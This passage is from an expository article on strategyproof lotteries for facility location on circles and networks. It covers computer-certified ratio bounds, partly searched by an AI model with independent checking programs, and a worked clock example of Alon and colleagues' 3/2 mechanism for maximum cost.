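Expected distances stay the same, so a strategyproof lottery for the full circle becomes a strategyproof lottery for the finite set of points, with a ratio that is no higher. If 1.0591 is a lower bound on the ratio of these lotteries for the finite set, it is also a lower bound for the full circle. Meir had used a similar reduction to get the first lower bounds, but Rogowski and Dziubiński found that it could fail to preserve strategyproofness, and they corrected it.

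A computer can solve the finite problem as a linear program. With 24 allowed times and three agents, there are 24³ = 13,824 profiles, and the unknowns are the probabilities of the 24 outcomes for each profile. Strategyproofness and the bound on total cost are linear inequalities in these unknowns. To prove that no solution has a ratio below some value, it is enough to find weights for which the weighted sum of the inequalities contradicts any lower ratio. A program can then check the weights with exact arithmetic.

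For the upper bound, Rogowski and Dziubiński needed lotteries that a computer could check on infinitely many profiles, so they divided the space of profiles into finitely many regions. Within each region, the lottery mixes a few simple rules, such as building at the first agent's report, with probabilities that change linearly with the reports. Meir's arc lottery has this form because its probabilities are proportional to arc lengths.

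Distances on a network are also linear within small enough regions. An agent's expected cost is a sum of probabilities multiplied by distances, so it is quadratic within each region. Checking that a lottery is strategyproof and achieves a given ratio therefore requires finitely many tests of whether a quadratic function is ever negative. A failed test returns the locations at which the lottery breaks the requirement.

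Large language models carried out the search, using a mathematical framework and checking programs from Rogowski and Dziubiński. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 chose the tasks, ran more than 100 experiments and assessed the results. The bounds don't depend on the model's reasoning, because the checking programs accept only lotteries and lower bounds that pass every test.

The true optimum is probably close to the lower end of the range. Rogowski and Dziubiński separately searched for lotteries with a stronger property than strategyproofness, which requires that an agent's expected cost never fall as its report moves further along a shortest path from its true location. This gives a finite list of linear conditions on the lottery. With 128 points on the circle, their program found a lottery with a ratio of about 1.0723. Unlike the other two figures, this one is not certified, because they calculated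 it with rounded numbers. The experiment also doesn't show how much the stronger property raises the best achievable ratio, although every onto, deterministic, strategyproof rule on a network has this property.

The same methods work on networks with several cycles. If three equally long roads connect two junctions, the best ratio for three agents is between 1.0782 and 1.2028, while random dictatorship has a ratio of 4/3. For six agents and six such roads, no strategyproof lottery has a ratio below 1.1402. Rogowski and Dziubiński report 13 lotteries on different networks, all with lower ratios than random dictatorship. For larger groups on arbitrary networks, random dictatorship's ratio of 2 − 2/n remains the general guarantee.

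### Maximum cost on a circle

A cycle matters much less when the planner wants to minimize the maximum cost. The best deterministic ratio is 2, as on a line. Alon and colleagues combined two rules into a randomized mechanism that achieves a ratio of 3/2 on a circle, again as on a line.

If all agents are within one half of the circle, the planner treats that half as a line and uses the left-right-midpoint lottery. Otherwise, the planner marks the point directly opposite each agent. These points divide the circle into gaps. The planner picks a gap at random, with probability proportional to its length, and builds at its midpoint.

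For colleagues who want 00:00, 10:00 and 21:00, the opposite times are 12:00, 22:00 and 09:00. The table shows the three gaps.

| Gap | Midpoint | Probability | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 to 12:00 | 10:30 | 3/24 | 10.5 hours |
| 12:00 to 22:00 | 17:00 | 10/24 | 7 hours |
| 22:00 to 09:00 | 03:30 | 11/24 | 6.5 hours |

The best opposite time is the midpoint of the longest gap, because a colleague close to the opposite time is far from the backup. The expected largest distance is about 7.2 hours, or 1.11 times the lowest possible.

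We can check the general bound on the clock. If a gap takes up a fraction u of the clock, the farthest agent from the midpoint of the remaining arc is 12(1 − u) hours away. When u is the fraction for the longest gap, the lowest possible maximum cost is 12(1 − u). The expected maximum cost is 12 times 1 minus the sum of the squared fractions, which is at most 12(1 − u²). The ratio is therefore at most (1 − u²)/(1 − u) = 1 + u. Since the agents are not all within one half of the circle, u is less than 1/2, and the ratio is less than 3/2.

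Strategyproofness is harder to prove, because an agent might gain by making the planner switch from one lottery to the other. Alon and colleagues remark that such combinations are usually not strategyproof, but they prove that this one is. It is not group strategyproof, and they leave open whether any group strategyproof lottery achieves 3/2 on a circle.

For maximum cost, a circle is therefore easier than some trees, where lotteries can barely improve on a ratio of 2 for large groups. A circle is also easier than a star when there are two facilities. Fotakis and Tzamos cite a deterministic strategyproof rule by Lu and colleagues with a ratio of n − 1 for total cost on a circle.
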